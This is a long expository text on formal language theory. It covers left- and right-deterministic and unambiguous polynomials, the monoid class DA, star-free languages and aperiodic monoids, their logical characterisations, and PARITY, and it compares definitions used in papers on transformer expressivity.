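Any condition on a fixed number of final symbols gives a right-deterministic polynomial. For instance, the strings that end with bab form the monomial $\Sigma^*b\,\emptyset^*a\,\emptyset^*b\,\emptyset^*$. Li and Cotterell (2026) use a variant, the language of strings with an a among the last $k$ positions. For $k = 2$ and the alphabet {a, b}, this language is the disjoint union $\Sigma^*a + \Sigma^*ab$.

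A right-deterministic language can also depend on symbols arbitrarily far from the end. The example in Li and Cotterell's experiments is RDP-1:

$$(\Sigma \setminus \{b_0\})^*\; a\; (\Sigma \setminus \{a, b_1\})^*$$

The block after the marker excludes a, so the marker must be the last a in the string. No $b_0$ may come before it and no $b_1$ after it. The minimal DFA has three states and a dead state:

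| State | Meaning | On a | On $b_0$ | On $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | no $b_0$ so far, and no a since the start or since the last $b_1$ | $q_1$ | dead | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ (accepting) | no $b_0$ so far, and no $b_1$ since the last a | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_0$ |
| $q_2$ (accepting) | a $b_0$ after the last a, with no $b_1$ since that a | dead | $q_2$ | dead |

All other symbols leave the state unchanged. The symbols a and $b_1$ move the automaton back and forth between $q_0$ and $q_1$, so RDP-1 is not a left-deterministic polynomial. Li and Cotterell note that the symmetrical left-deterministic language, LDP-1, needs only two states besides the dead one. RDP-1 needs an extra state because the automaton reads it in the unfavourable direction, and at each a must allow for both the possibility that this is the last a and the possibility that another will follow.

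### Unique factorisation

Left-determinism and right-determinism both leave only one way to fit a string into the pattern. Schützenberger made this common property the definition of a class in 1976. A monomial is unambiguous if every string $w$ in it has exactly one factorisation

$$w = w_0\, a_1\, w_1\, a_2 \cdots a_n\, w_n \quad \text{with } w_k \in \Sigma_k^* \text{ for every } k.$$

An unambiguous polynomial is a finite disjoint union of unambiguous monomials.

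Every left-deterministic monomial is unambiguous. Suppose a string had two different factorisations, and let $a_k$ be the first marker whose position differs between them. The block before $a_k$ starts at the same position in both, so in the factorisation with the later $a_k$, that block contains the earlier occurrence. Then $a_k \in \Sigma_{k-1}$, contradicting left-determinism. The mirrored argument covers right-deterministic monomials. So every left-deterministic polynomial is an unambiguous polynomial, and the inclusion is strict because LAST is unambiguous but not left-deterministic.

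A monomial can be unambiguous without being deterministic in either direction. One example is $a\Sigma^*a$, the strings of length two or more that begin and end with $a$. Its factorisation is unique because only the first and last symbols can be the markers. It is not deterministic in either direction because both markers belong to $\Sigma$, the alphabet of the block between them.

As with left-determinism, a language is unambiguous if at least one of its descriptions is. The expression $\Sigma^*a\Sigma^*$ matches the string $aa$ in two ways, but $(\Sigma \setminus \{a\})^*a\Sigma^*$ describes the same language unambiguously.

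### The monoid class DA

Schützenberger proved that a regular language is an unambiguous polynomial exactly when its syntactic monoid belongs to a class now called DA. A finite monoid is in DA if all its elements satisfy

$$(xyz)^\omega\, y\, (xyz)^\omega = (xyz)^\omega.$$

In words, once a string has repeated xyz often enough, inserting a stray y between two such stretches makes no difference. Every R-trivial monoid satisfies the equation. Multiplying $(xyz)^\omega$ on the right by $x$, or by $xy$, changes nothing in such a monoid, so

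$$(xyz)^\omega y = (xyz)^\omega x y = (xyz)^\omega,$$

and multiplying by $(xyz)^\omega$ on the right gives the equation of DA. This is the algebraic version of the inclusion.

The equation follows from unique factorisation. To prove this, let $L$ be an unambiguous monomial with $n$ markers, and let $p$ be the string $xyz$. Choose $N$ larger than $n$ such that $p^N$ represents the element $(xyz)^\omega$ of the syntactic monoid. We have to show that, for any strings $u$ and $v$, $up^Nv$ is in $L$ if and only if $up^Nyp^Nv$ is in $L$.

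Suppose first that $up^Nv$ is in $L$. There are more copies of $p$ than markers, so some copy contains no marker and lies inside a single block. That block allows every symbol of $p$, so replacing the copy with any string over those symbols gives another string in $L$. If $i$ copies come before it and $N-1-i$ come after it, replacing it with $p^{N-i}\,y\,p^{i+1}$ gives $up^Nyp^Nv$.

Suppose that $up^Nyp^Nv$ is in $L$. Each $p^N$ contains a copy of $p$ without markers. Let $m$ be the string between these two copies. If $m$ contained a marker, the two copies would lie in different blocks, both of which allow every symbol of $p$, and so every symbol of $m$. Writing $m$ twice in a row would then give a string that is still in $L$ but has two factorisations. The markers could go in the first $m$, with the second $m$ in the later block, or in the second $m$, with the first $m$ in the earlier block.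 This contradicts unambiguity, so $m$ contains no marker, and one block contains the entire stretch from one copy to the other. Replacing that stretch by a suitable number of $p$'s shows that $up^{2N}v$ is in $L$, and so is $up^Nv$, because $p^{2N}$ is interchangeable with $p^N$.

Both steps apply to each monomial in a finite union, so every unambiguous polynomial satisfies the equation. The converse, that every language whose monoid is in DA has an unambiguous description, is the harder half of Schützenberger's theorem.

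The equation gives a mechanical test, since one can compute the syntactic monoid from a DFA and check every triple of elements. LAST has 27 such triples. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are not all [ε], then $(xyz)^\omega$ is determined by the last symbol of $xyz$, and both sides of the equation end with that symbol.

### Two variables and two directions

The class has several other descriptions, which logicians and automata theorists found over the following decades.

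| A language is an unambiguous polynomial exactly when | Proved by |
|---|---|
| its syntactic monoid is in DA | Schützenberger (1976) |
| the language and its complement are both polynomials | Pin and Weil (1997) |
| a first-order formula with two variables defines it | Thérien and Wilke (1998) |
| a formula of LTL[P, F] defines it | Etessami, Vardi and Wilke (2002) |
| a partially ordered two-way DFA recognises it | Schwentick, Thérien and Vollmer (2001) |

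Pin and Weil's condition requires a language and its complement both to be polynomials, without reference to ambiguity. LAST meets it because its complement, the empty string and all strings that end with another symbol, is also a polynomial. LT-2 is a monomial too, but it fails the condition because its complement is not a polynomial.

First-order logic describes a string with variables that stand for positions, the order $<$ between positions, and the quantifiers "there is" and "for all". The two-variable fragment, $\text{FO}^2[<]$, allows only the names $x$ and $y$, but a formula may reuse a name once it no longer needs the old position. Li and Cotterell give the example of strings that contain abc as a subsequence:

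$$\exists x\,\big(c(x) \wedge \exists y < x\,\big(b(y) \wedge \exists x < y\; a(x)\big)\big)$$

This formula describes three positions with only two variables. The variable for the position of the c can be reused for the a, because the position of the c is no longer needed at that point. Every quantifier in this example ranges over positions to the left of the current one. Li and Cotterell prove that two-variable formulas restricted in this way define exactly the languages of LTL[P].

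With quantifiers in both directions, RDP-1 is easy to define. The temporal formula is

$$\mathbf{P}\big(a \wedge \neg\mathbf{F}(a \vee b_1) \wedge \neg\mathbf{P}\,b_0\big),$$

which requires an a with no a or $b_1$ after it and no $b_0$ before it. Replacing P and F by quantifiers over earlier and later positions turns any such formula into a two-variable one, because the names $x$ and $y$ can alternate from one level of nesting to the next. For the return journey, take a formula "there is a $y$ such that φ(x, y)" and consider the cases $y < x$, $y = x$ and $y > x$ separately. Once the order is fixed, the rest of φ combines statements about $x$ alone with statements about $y$ alone. One can move the statements about $x$ out of the quantifier by distinguishing cases according to which of them are true. What remains says that some earlier or later position has a certain property, which P and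 F can express.

A two-way DFA has a head that can move in either direction over the string, with a marker at each end so that it knows when to turn. It is partially ordered if it never returns to a state it has left. For RDP-1, three states suffice:

| State | Head moves | Stays in the state on | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | every symbol | right end: go to state 2 |
| 2 | left | every symbol except a and $b_1$ | a: go to state 3; $b_1$ or left end: reject |
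| 3 | left | every symbol except $b_0$ | $b_0$: reject; left end: accept |

The one-way DFA had to update its state at each a, since that a might be the last. The two-way DFA first moves to the end of the string, so the first a it reads on the way back is the last a.

Left-deterministic and unambiguous polynomials can both be described in terms of a reader who moves through a string by jumping to the nearest occurrence of a chosen symbol. For left-deterministic polynomials, the reader starts at the left end and jumps only to the right. For unambiguous polynomials, the reader may start at either end and change direction, but the number of jumps must not depend on the string. *Deterministic Logics for UL* (Pandya and Shah, 2014) studies logics built on this idea, including one whose operators jump to the next or previous occurrence of a given symbol (UL stands for "unambiguous languages").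 Evaluating a formula in these logics parses the string in a unique way, just as an unambiguous polynomial matches a string in at most one way.

### Two definitions in the transformer literature

Recent papers on transformers define "unambiguous" in two ways, which give different classes. The May 2025 version of Li and Cotterell's first paper calls a monomial unambiguous if it is left-deterministic or right-deterministic. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026), a study of the rotary positional encodings common in language models, uses the same wording. Li and Cotterell's May 2026 paper instead requires a unique factorisation, as Schützenberger did.

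The language $a\Sigma^*a$ already separates them. Jerad and colleagues give it as an example of an unambiguous monomial, which is correct if unambiguous means unique factorisation, but not under the definition they state. It is not a finite union of left-deterministic and right-deterministic monomials either. Suppose it were, with $\Sigma = \{a, b\}$. For a suitably large $N$, one of the monomials would contain $(ab)^Na$. If that monomial were left-deterministic, the equation for such monomials would put $(ab)^N$ in it as well, but this string ends with $b$ and so is not in $a\Sigma^*a$. If it were right-deterministic, then since $(ab)^Na = a(ba)^N$, it would also contain $(ba)^N$, which is not in $a\Sigma^*a$ because it begins with $b$.

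One might try to repair the narrower definition by also allowing intersections, since $a\Sigma^*a$ consists of the strings that begin with a, end with a and have at least two symbols. This is still not enough. Every left-deterministic polynomial and every right-deterministic polynomial satisfies

$$(xy)^\omega\, x\, (zx)^\omega = (xy)^\omega\, (zx)^\omega.$$

An R-trivial monoid satisfies $(xy)^\omega x = (xy)^\omega$, and an L-trivial monoid satisfies $x(zx)^\omega = (zx)^\omega$. Unions, intersections and complements preserve each equation, because two strings that are interchangeable in each of several languages are interchangeable in any such combination of them.

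Now consider the language

$$\Sigma^*\,ab\,\{b,c\}^*$$

over $\Sigma = \{a,b,c\}$. Written as a monomial, it has the markers a and b with an empty block between them. Only b's and c's may follow the b, so the a has to be the last a in the string and the b has to be the symbol right after it. The factorisation is unique. But with $x = b$, $y = ca$ and $z = c$, the two sides of the equation become

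$$(bca)^n\, b\, (cb)^n \quad\text{and}\quad (bca)^n\, (cb)^n.$$

For every $n \ge 1$, a $b$ follows the last $a$ in the left string and a $c$ follows it in the right string, so only the left string is in the language. Therefore, no Boolean combination of left-deterministic and right-deterministic polynomials gives this language.

LTL[P, F] can define it, as the theorem of Etessami, Vardi and Wilke requires. Let λ stand for $a \wedge \neg\mathbf{F}\,a$, which is true only at the last a. The formula is

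$$\mathbf{P}\big(b \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\lambda \wedge \neg\mathbf{P}\,\mathbf{P}\,\lambda\big).$$

P λ is true everywhere after the last a, and P P λ is true starting two positions after it, so the b must be directly next to that a. The logic has no operator for "the previous position", but it can express adjacency to a position it can single out. In LT-2, any of the a's may be the one with a b next to it, so this method no longer works.

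The equivalences with DA, two-variable logic and LTL[P, F] therefore hold only under the unique-factorisation definition, although the May 2025 text and the 2026 paper on rotary encodings both list them, the latter in a version with modular counting. Little else in those papers depends on which definition is used. Li and Cotterell's characterisation of transformers concerns left-deterministic polynomials, and both of their test languages for the larger class, LAST and RDP-1, are right-deterministic and so meet either definition. A sentence in Li and Cotterell's May 2026 paper may still mislead readers, because it says that LTL[P] cannot define $\Sigma^*a$ because the language is "not right-deterministic". The language is right-deterministic, and LTL[P] cannot define it because it is not left-deterministic.

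### Changing sides

The narrower definition differs from unambiguity because it fixes one direction for the whole monomial. The two coincide if the direction can be chosen separately at each marker. Place and Zeitoun prove this in a general form, by building languages up one concatenation at a time. They call a concatenation $KaL$ right-deterministic if no string in $L$ ends with a string from $aL$, so that a reader coming from the right can recognise the marker. The unambiguous polynomials are exactly the languages that can be built from the piecewise testable languages by disjoint unions and by left-deterministic and right-deterministic concatenations, in any order.

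The language $\Sigma^*ab\{b,c\}^*$ is built with one right-deterministic and one left-deterministic concatenation. Splitting it at the last a gives $\Sigma^*$ on the left and $b\{b,c\}^*$ on the right. This concatenation is right-deterministic because the right-hand part contains no a. The right-hand part is itself a left-deterministic concatenation of the empty string, the marker b and $\{b,c\}^*$. The corresponding two-way automaton moves left from the end of the string to the last a, then reverses and checks that the next symbol is a b.

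The Trotter-Weil hierarchy ranks unambiguous polynomials by how often a description has to switch between left-deterministic and right-deterministic concatenation. The piecewise testable languages are at the bottom, and the next level consists of two classes, the left-deterministic and the right-deterministic polynomials. Closing the right-deterministic polynomials under disjoint unions and left-deterministic concatenation gives one class of the next pair, and closing the left-deterministic polynomials under disjoint unions and right-deterministic concatenation gives the other. Repeating this step gives further pairs, and the union of all the levels is the class of unambiguous polynomials. The language $\Sigma^*ab\{b,c\}^*$ first appears in the pair just above the left-deterministic and right-deterministic polynomials.

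Kufleitner and Waechter (2015) give an algorithm that decides whether two expressions, such as $(xy)^\omega x$ and $(xy)^\omega$, are equal in every monoid of a given level of this hierarchy. It runs in nondeterministic logarithmic space, and they also give faster deterministic versions that run in polynomial time. They apply this work to decide separability by the corners of the hierarchy, which are the paired classes at every level. Two regular languages are separable by a corner if some language in it contains all of one and none of the other.

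## Star-free languages and adjacent symbols

Unions, intersections and complements of unambiguous polynomials are again unambiguous polynomials, but concatenations need not be. The strings that end with a form an unambiguous polynomial, and so do the strings that begin with b. Concatenating these two languages gives

$$\Sigma^*a \cdot b\Sigma^* = \Sigma^*ab\Sigma^*,$$

which is LT-2, the language of strings that contain ab as adjacent symbols. Over an alphabet of three or more symbols, LT-2 is not an unambiguous polynomial. The star-free languages are the class one gets by allowing concatenation as freely as union and complement.

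### Expressions without the star

A star-free expression is a regular expression that may use complement, written $\alpha^c$, but not the Kleene star. A language is star-free if a star-free expression describes it.

The name is confusing, because $\Sigma^*$ is a star-free language. A language is star-free if it has an expression without a star, and $\Sigma^*$ can be written as $\emptyset^c$, the complement of the empty set. As Bojańczyk remarks, an expression with neither star nor complement can describe only a finite language, so any star-free expression for an infinite language must use complement.

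The same trick works for any subset $B$ of the alphabet. A string belongs to $B^*$ exactly when it contains no symbol from outside $B$, so

$$B^* = \Big(\bigcup_{a \notin B} \emptyset^c\, a\, \emptyset^c\Big)^c.$$

Over {a, b}, for example, $b^*$ is $(\emptyset^c\, a\, \emptyset^c)^c$, the set of strings with no a. If $B$ is empty, the formula gives the language that contains only ε. $\Sigma^*$ and $B^*$ can therefore serve as abbreviations in star-free expressions. Concatenating the expressions for $\{a\}^*$ and $\{b\}^*$ gives one for $a^*b^*$. A shorter expression over {a, b} is $(\Sigma^*ba\Sigma^*)^c$, because a string has all its a's before all its b's exactly when no b stands directly before an a.

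Stars over longer strings are less predictable. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, where the attention in question is unique hard attention, give this expression for $(ab)^*$ over {a, b}:

$$(ab)^* = (b\Sigma^* + \Sigma^*a + \Sigma^*aa\Sigma^* + \Sigma^*bb\Sigma^*)^c.$$

A nonempty string that avoids all four patterns begins with a, ends with b and alternates between the two. (With a and b as opening and closing brackets, these are the balanced strings of depth at most 1.) No star-free expression describes the language $(aa)^*$, although it looks just as simple.

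A polynomial is a finite union of monomials, and each monomial is a concatenation of single symbols and blocks of the form $B^*$. Because $B^*$ has a star-free expression, every unambiguous polynomial is star-free. The proof doesn't use unambiguity, so it applies to every polynomial, including LT-2.

Some star-free languages, such as $(ab)^*$, are not polynomials of any kind. Suppose $(ab)^*$ were a polynomial, and let $N$ be larger than the number of markers in any of its monomials. In the monomial that contains $(ab)^N$, at least one copy of $ab$ has no marker and so lies inside a single block. That block allows both $a$ and $b$, so replacing this copy with $ba$ gives another string in the monomial. That string is not in $(ab)^*$, a contradiction.

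### Aperiodic monoids

Schützenberger proved in 1965 that a language is star-free exactly when its syntactic monoid is finite and aperiodic, meaning that every element $x$ satisfies

$$x^\omega x = x^\omega.$$

This means that once a string contains enough consecutive copies of $x$, adding another copy to the run never changes whether the string is in the language, whatever comes before or after them.

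One half of the theorem has a short proof. Call $p$ a threshold for a language $L$ if, for all strings $u$, $v$ and $x$ and all $n \ge p$,

$$ux^nv \in L \iff ux^{n+1}v \in L.$$

The empty language has threshold 0. A language that consists of one single-symbol string has threshold 2, because two copies of a nonempty $x$ are too long. A complement has the same threshold as the original language, and a union has the larger of the two thresholds.

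For the remaining operation, concatenation, suppose $K$ has threshold $p$ and $L$ has threshold $q$. Then $p+q+1$ is a threshold for $KL$. Take $n \ge p+q+1$ and split $ux^nv$ into a part in $K$ and a part in $L$. The split cuts through at most one copy of $x$, which leaves at least $p+q$ whole copies. So the first part contains at least $p$ of them or the second part at least $q$, and we can add a copy there without leaving $K$ or $L$. For the other direction, split $ux^{n+1}v$. At least $p+q+1$ copies are whole, so one part contains more whole copies than its threshold, and we can remove one from it. Every star-free language therefore has a threshold. Star-free expressions also only use operations that preserve regularity, so the language is regular with an aperiodic monoid.

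Aperiodicity gives a second proof that unambiguous polynomials are star-free. Their monoids satisfy $(xyz)^\omega y (xyz)^\omega = (xyz)^\omega$. Setting $x$ and $z$ to the identity gives $y^\omega y\, y^\omega = y^\omega$. The left-hand side equals $y^\omega y$, so $y^\omega y = y^\omega$ and the monoids are aperiodic.

### Counter-free automata

McNaughton and Papert's 1971 book *Counter-Free Automata* describes the same class in terms of DFAs. *Transformers with unique-hard attention*, a chapter of course notes from 2024, defines a DFA as counter-free if there is a number $N$ such that, for every string $w$ and every $n \ge N$, reading $w^n$ has the same effect on every state as reading $w^{n+1}$. A language is star-free exactly when its minimal DFA is counter-free. This condition is equivalent to the syntactic monoid being aperiodic, because the monoid's elements correspond to the effects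 of strings on the minimal DFA.

Equivalently, a DFA is counter-free if no string, read repeatedly, takes it around a cycle of two or more states. If some $w$ did, then for every $n$, $w^n$ and $w^{n+1}$ would take the DFA from any state on that cycle to different states. If no string does, then a DFA that reads any $w$ repeatedly, starting from any state, settles in one state after at most as many repetitions as it has states.

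The minimal DFA of $(ab)^*$ is not partially ordered, because it has a cycle between $q_0$ and $q_1$, but it is counter-free, because no string swaps these two states. The string ab takes $q_0$ back to $q_0$ and $q_1$ to the dead state, while ba takes $q_1$ back to $q_1$ and $q_0$ to the dead state. The DFA of $(aa)^*$ is not counter-free, because the symbol a swaps its two live states.

A counter-free DFA can count up to a fixed number, but it cannot count in a cycle, as it would have to do to tell even numbers from odd ones. For example, the language TWO, the strings with at least two a's, is star-free, and so is the language of strings with exactly seventeen a's. The course notes' intuition that a counter-free DFA can test "whether something happens, but not how many times it happens" is therefore slightly too strong.

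The "counter" in "counter-free" is a cycle inside the finite automaton itself. It is unrelated to the counters of counter languages, which are integers that a machine stores in addition to its state. Counter languages are the largest of the five classes, and they include every language of a counter-free DFA because a counter machine may leave its counters unused.

### First-order logic and "since"

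McNaughton and Papert also proved that the star-free languages are those definable in first-order logic with the order $<$ on positions, with no limit on the number of variables. A formula for LT-2 is

$$\exists x\, \exists y\, \big(a(x) \wedge b(y) \wedge x < y \wedge \neg\exists z\,(x < z \wedge z < y)\big).$$

The formula is true when an a comes before a b with no position between them. Two variables must mark the positions of the a and the b while a third ranges over the positions between them. Li and Cotterell note that three variables suffice for every first-order definable language.

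Translating a star-free expression into a formula is routine, since concatenation becomes "there is a place to split the string". Bojańczyk proves the other direction by induction on quantifier depth. Two strings are in the same group for depth $k$ if no sentence of depth $k$ distinguishes them, and there are finitely many groups. Two strings then agree on all sentences of depth $k+1$ exactly when they belong to the same languages of the form $KaL$, where $K$ and $L$ are groups for depth $k$ and $a$ is a symbol. Each group for depth $k+1$ is therefore a Boolean combination of these concatenations, so it is star-free if the groups for depth $k$ are. The same induction shows that, for $k \ge 1$, no sentence of depth $k$ distinguishes $w^{2^k-1}$ from $w^{2^k}$, which limits how far a sentence can count.

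In 1968 Kamp had already proved that linear temporal logic can define everything that first-order logic can. The other past operators are special cases of S ("since"). In φ S ψ, φ has to hold at every position between the current one and an earlier ψ. If φ is "true", those positions can be anything, and if φ is "false", there cannot be any:

$$\mathbf{P}\,\psi = \text{true}\;\mathbf{S}\;\psi, \qquad \mathbf{Y}\,\psi = \text{false}\;\mathbf{S}\;\psi.$$

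LT-2 requires a b whose previous symbol is an a, so it has the formula

$$\text{true}\;\mathbf{S}\;\big(b \wedge (\text{false}\;\mathbf{S}\;a)\big).$$

On the string acab, the inner formula false S a holds at positions 2 and 4, each just after an a. The symbol at position 4 is b, so the whole formula is true at position 5, just past the end. On acb, the inner formula holds only at position 2, where the symbol is c, so the whole formula is false.

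"Since" can also relate two positions separated by a gap of any length. Over the alphabet {a, b, #}, the formula P(# ∧ (b S #)) defines the strings in which two #'s have nothing but b's between them. A fixed number of "previous position" operators cannot do this, because the gap can be arbitrarily long.

The hardest step in these equivalences is going from an aperiodic monoid to a description of the language. Bojańczyk follows a 1999 proof by Wilke, which treats each symbol as the monoid element it stands for and builds LTL formulas that determine the product of all the symbols in a string. If there is only one symbol, its powers eventually stop changing, so counting up to a fixed number is enough. If multiplying by any symbol on the left changes nothing, the product is the last symbol.

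Otherwise, some symbol $c$ changes at least one element when it multiplies on the left. Aperiodicity guarantees that this multiplication is not a permutation of the elements. A permutation $\pi$ that satisfies $\pi^\omega\pi = \pi^\omega$ must be the identity, because we can cancel $\pi^\omega$ from both sides. So the products $cs$, taken over all elements $s$, form a strictly smaller set, which is still closed under multiplication. Now cut the string before each run of $c$'s, as in

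$$ab \;|\; ccba \;|\; ca.$$

The stretches without $c$ use fewer symbols, so by induction there are formulas for their products. Each piece that starts with $c$ and continues with other symbols has a product in the smaller set, so by induction there are also formulas for the product of these pieces. The parts left over at the two ends of the string are easy to add. The argument fails for a monoid with a nontrivial group, such as that of $(aa)^*$, because multiplying by an element can permute the monoid's elements without being the identity.

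### LT-2 over two and three symbols

The expression $\Sigma^*ab\Sigma^*$ is ambiguous, since either ab in abab could supply the markers. To show that no other expression is unambiguous, it is enough to violate the equation

$$(xyz)^\omega\, y\, (xyz)^\omega = (xyz)^\omega,$$

which holds for all unambiguous polynomials. Let the alphabet be {a, b, c}, and take $x = c$, $y = b$ and $z = ca$. The neighbouring pairs in $(cbca)^n$ are cb, bc, ca and ac, so ab never occurs. In $(cbca)^n\, b\, (cbca)^n$, the inserted b comes directly after an a. For every $n \ge 1$, then, the second string is in LT-2 and the first is not. The equation fails, and the inclusion of the unambiguous polynomials in the star-free languages is strict.

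The syntactic monoid of LT-2 is small enough to write out. The syntactic class of a nonempty string without ab depends only on whether adding an a before it would create ab and whether adding a b after it would.

| Element | Strings it contains |
|---|---|
| [ε] | the empty string |
| [a] | no ab; ends with a, does not begin with b |
| [b] | no ab; begins with b, does not end with a |
| [c] | no ab; nonempty, does not begin with b or end with a |
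| [ba] | no ab; begins with b and ends with a |
| [ab] | contains ab |

Every element except [ba] equals its own square, and the square of [ba] is [ab]. Every element x therefore satisfies x³ = x², so the monoid is aperiodic, as the syntactic monoid of a star-free language must be. The string cbca belongs to [a] because it ends with a, does not begin with b and does not contain ab. In the monoid, the failed equation becomes [a][b][a] = [a], which is false because the left side equals [ab].

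This calculation requires a string in [a] that contains a b. Over {a, b}, no such string exists, because it would have to switch directly from a to b. [a] then consists only of a, aa, aaa and so on, and the counterexample no longer works. For the same reason, LT-2 and PT-2 (an a with a b somewhere later) are the same language over two symbols. With a third symbol c, the string acb is in PT-2 but not in LT-2.

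The effect also appears in the minimal DFA, which has a state $q_0$ for strings without ab that do not end with a, a state $q_1$ for strings without ab that end with a, and an accepting state for strings that contain ab. The symbol a leads from $q_0$ to $q_1$, and c leads back. Without c, no symbol leads back, because a stays in $q_1$ and b leads to the accepting state. The two-symbol DFA is therefore partially ordered, which puts the language in the smallest of the five classes.

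The string $(cbca)^N$ also shows that the complement of LT-2 is not a polynomial. If a monomial with fewer than $N$ markers contained this string, some copy of cbca would lie inside a single block. That block would allow all three symbols, so replacing the copy with ab would give another string in the monomial.

A language is locally testable (LT) if, for some fixed $k$, membership depends only on the first and last $k-1$ symbols and on which substrings of length $k$ occur. Each of these conditions has a star-free expression, such as $\Sigma^*u\Sigma^*$ for "the substring $u$ occurs", so all locally testable languages are star-free. PT-2 over {a, b, c} is not locally testable. For $N \ge k$, the strings $c^Nac^Nbc^N$ and $c^Nbc^Nac^N$ have the same beginnings, endings and substrings of length $k$, but only the first has an a before a b. Star-free expressions can describe adjacency, long-distance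 order and combinations of the two.

### How hard it is to test a DFA

One can decide whether a regular language is star-free by minimising its DFA, computing the syntactic monoid and checking that every element satisfies $x^\omega x = x^\omega$. LT-2 requires only six checks, but the monoid of a minimal DFA with $n$ states can have as many as $n^n$ elements, which is ten billion for ten states.

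Searching for a cycle needs much less memory. The search guesses a string $w$ one symbol at a time and stores only a list of where $w$ sends each state. This list has $n$ entries, however long $w$ becomes. After each symbol, the search checks whether repeating $w$ would take the DFA around a cycle of two or more states. By Savitch's theorem, the guessing can be removed while keeping the memory polynomial in $n$, so the problem is in PSPACE.

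Stern had established this upper bound by 1985, along with a weaker lower bound. Cho and Huynh (1991), in *Finite-automaton aperiodicity is PSPACE-complete*, then proved that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE. A polynomial-time test therefore exists only if every problem solvable with polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time. *Regular expression star-freeness is PSPACE-complete* (1997) proves that the problem is also PSPACE-complete when the language is given by a regular expression, even though the equivalent DFA can be exponentially larger than the expression.

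Testing for star-freeness is much harder than the cycle test for the smallest class. Besides finding a cycle, one must determine whether repeating a single string can take the automaton around it, and that string may be much longer than the cycle.

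## Regular languages and PARITY

A DFA with two states recognises PARITY, the strings over {a, b} with an even number of b's. It starts in the accepting state, changes state on every b and stays in the same state on every a. PARITY is therefore regular and needs only one bit of memory, but it is not star-free, because repeated b's cycle the automaton between its two states. In the minimal DFA of a star-free language, repeating a string never cycles through two or more states.

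### Finite memory

A DFA retains no information about the symbols it has read except its current state. The Myhill-Nerode theorem uses this limit to characterize the regular languages. For a language $L$, let the future of a string $s$ be the set of all strings $u$ such that $su$ is in $L$. The theorem states that $L$ is regular exactly when only finitely many different futures occur, and that the minimal DFA then has one state for each future.

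For the proof, suppose first that a DFA with $n$ states recognises $L$. Strings that lead to the same state have the same future, so there are at most $n$ futures. Conversely, if there are finitely many futures, they can be the states of a DFA. The symbol $a$ leads from the future of $s$ to the future of $sa$, which consists of all $v$ such that $av$ is in the future of $s$. The initial state is the future of ε, and a future is accepting if it contains ε. This DFA recognises $L$, and by the first half of the proof no DFA for $L$ has fewer states.

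PARITY has two futures, because the rest of the string must have an even number of b's if the prefix does, and an odd number otherwise. The palindromes over {a, b} have infinitely many futures. The strings $ab, aab, aaab, \dots$ all have different futures, because appending $a^i$ to $a^ib$ gives a palindrome, but appending it to $a^jb$ does not when $j \ne i$.

Counting futures also shows that every star-free language is regular. The empty language has one future, and a language whose only string is a single symbol has three. Complement does not change the number of futures. If $K$ has $m$ futures and $L$ has $n$, their union has at most $mn$, because a string's futures in $K$ and in $L$ determine its future in the union.

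The string $su$ is in the concatenation $KL$ exactly when it can be cut into a string in $K$ followed by a string in $L$. If the cut falls inside $u$ or just before it, only the future of $s$ in $K$ matters. If the cut falls inside $s$, the part of $s$ before the cut must be in $K$, and the remainder $s_2$ must satisfy $s_2u \in L$. So we only need the future of $s$ in $K$ and the set of futures in $L$ of all such remainders. These have finitely many combinations, at most $m \cdot 2^n$.

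### A two-element group

For every $n$, exactly one of $b^n$ and $b^{n+1}$ is in PARITY, so they are never interchangeable. The equation $x^\omega x = x^\omega$ therefore fails for $x = b$, so PARITY is not star-free. This makes the star-free languages a proper subset of the regular languages.

The syntactic monoid of PARITY has two elements, [ε] and [b], with [b][b] = [ε]. A second b undoes the first, so the monoid is a group, which means that every element has an inverse. $U_1$, the syntactic monoid of the language of strings that contain an a, also has two elements. Its multiplication table differs only in that [a][a] = [a], so reading a second a changes nothing.

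A finite monoid satisfies $x^\omega x = x^\omega$ for every $x$ exactly when it contains no group with more than one element. If $x^\omega x \ne x^\omega$ for some $x$, the elements $x^\omega, x^\omega x, x^\omega x^2, \dots$ run through a cycle and form a group with identity $x^\omega$. Conversely, if the monoid contains a group with an element $g$ other than the identity, then $g^\omega$ is the identity of that group and $g^\omega g = g \ne g^\omega$. By Schützenberger's theorem, a regular language is therefore star-free exactly when its syntactic monoid contains no group with more than one element. Tesson and Thérien use this form of the theorem in *Logic Meets Algebra*.

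### Modular counting

First-order logic can define PARITY if one adds a modular quantifier. The quantifier $\exists^{i \bmod m} x$ means that the number of positions $x$ with some property leaves remainder $i$ on division by $m$, so the formula $\exists^{0 \bmod 2} x\; b(x)$ defines PARITY. Such conditions suffice for any language whose syntactic monoid is a commutative group, because membership depends only on the number of occurrences of each symbol modulo some fixed $m$.

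Modular quantifiers also combine with ordinary ones. An example from Tesson and Thérien is

$$\exists x\,\big(b(x) \wedge \exists^{0 \bmod 2} y\,(y < x \wedge a(y))\big),$$

which defines the strings that have a b with an even number of a's before it. The minimal DFA for this language has an accepting state that it never leaves, and two other states that the symbol a swaps.

First-order logic with order and modular quantifiers still cannot define every regular language. It defines exactly those whose syntactic monoids contain only solvable groups, which are groups that can be built from commutative ones in finitely many steps. The group of all permutations of five objects is not solvable, so the logic cannot define the language whose symbols are the 120 permutations and whose strings compose to the identity. This language is regular because a DFA with 120 states can recognise it by storing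 the composition so far. Strobl and colleagues give it as an example of a regular language that transformers probably cannot recognise without intermediate steps, even in models that allow more than a fixed number of bits of precision. PARITY is thus one of the easier regular languages outside the star-free class.

### Counting positions and counting symbols

The language $(aa)^*$ consists of the even-length strings over the alphabet {a}. Its syntactic monoid is the same two-element group, with [a] in place of [b], so $(aa)^*$ is not star-free either. The two languages differ greatly, however, for a device that knows the position of each symbol. If every position is labeled "odd" or "even", the last label decides membership in $(aa)^*$. These labels alone cannot decide PARITY, since abb and aba have the same length but only abb is in PARITY.

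Boolean circuits make the difference precise. A Boolean circuit is an acyclic network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one per length. A language is in the class AC⁰ if it is recognised by a family with bounded depth and at most polynomially many gates in the input length, where AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. A transformer resembles such a family because its number of layers does not grow with the input either.

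For $(aa)^*$, the circuit for length $n$ can ignore its input and output yes if $n$ is even and no if $n$ is odd. The same method puts every language whose membership depends only on length into AC⁰, including undecidable ones.

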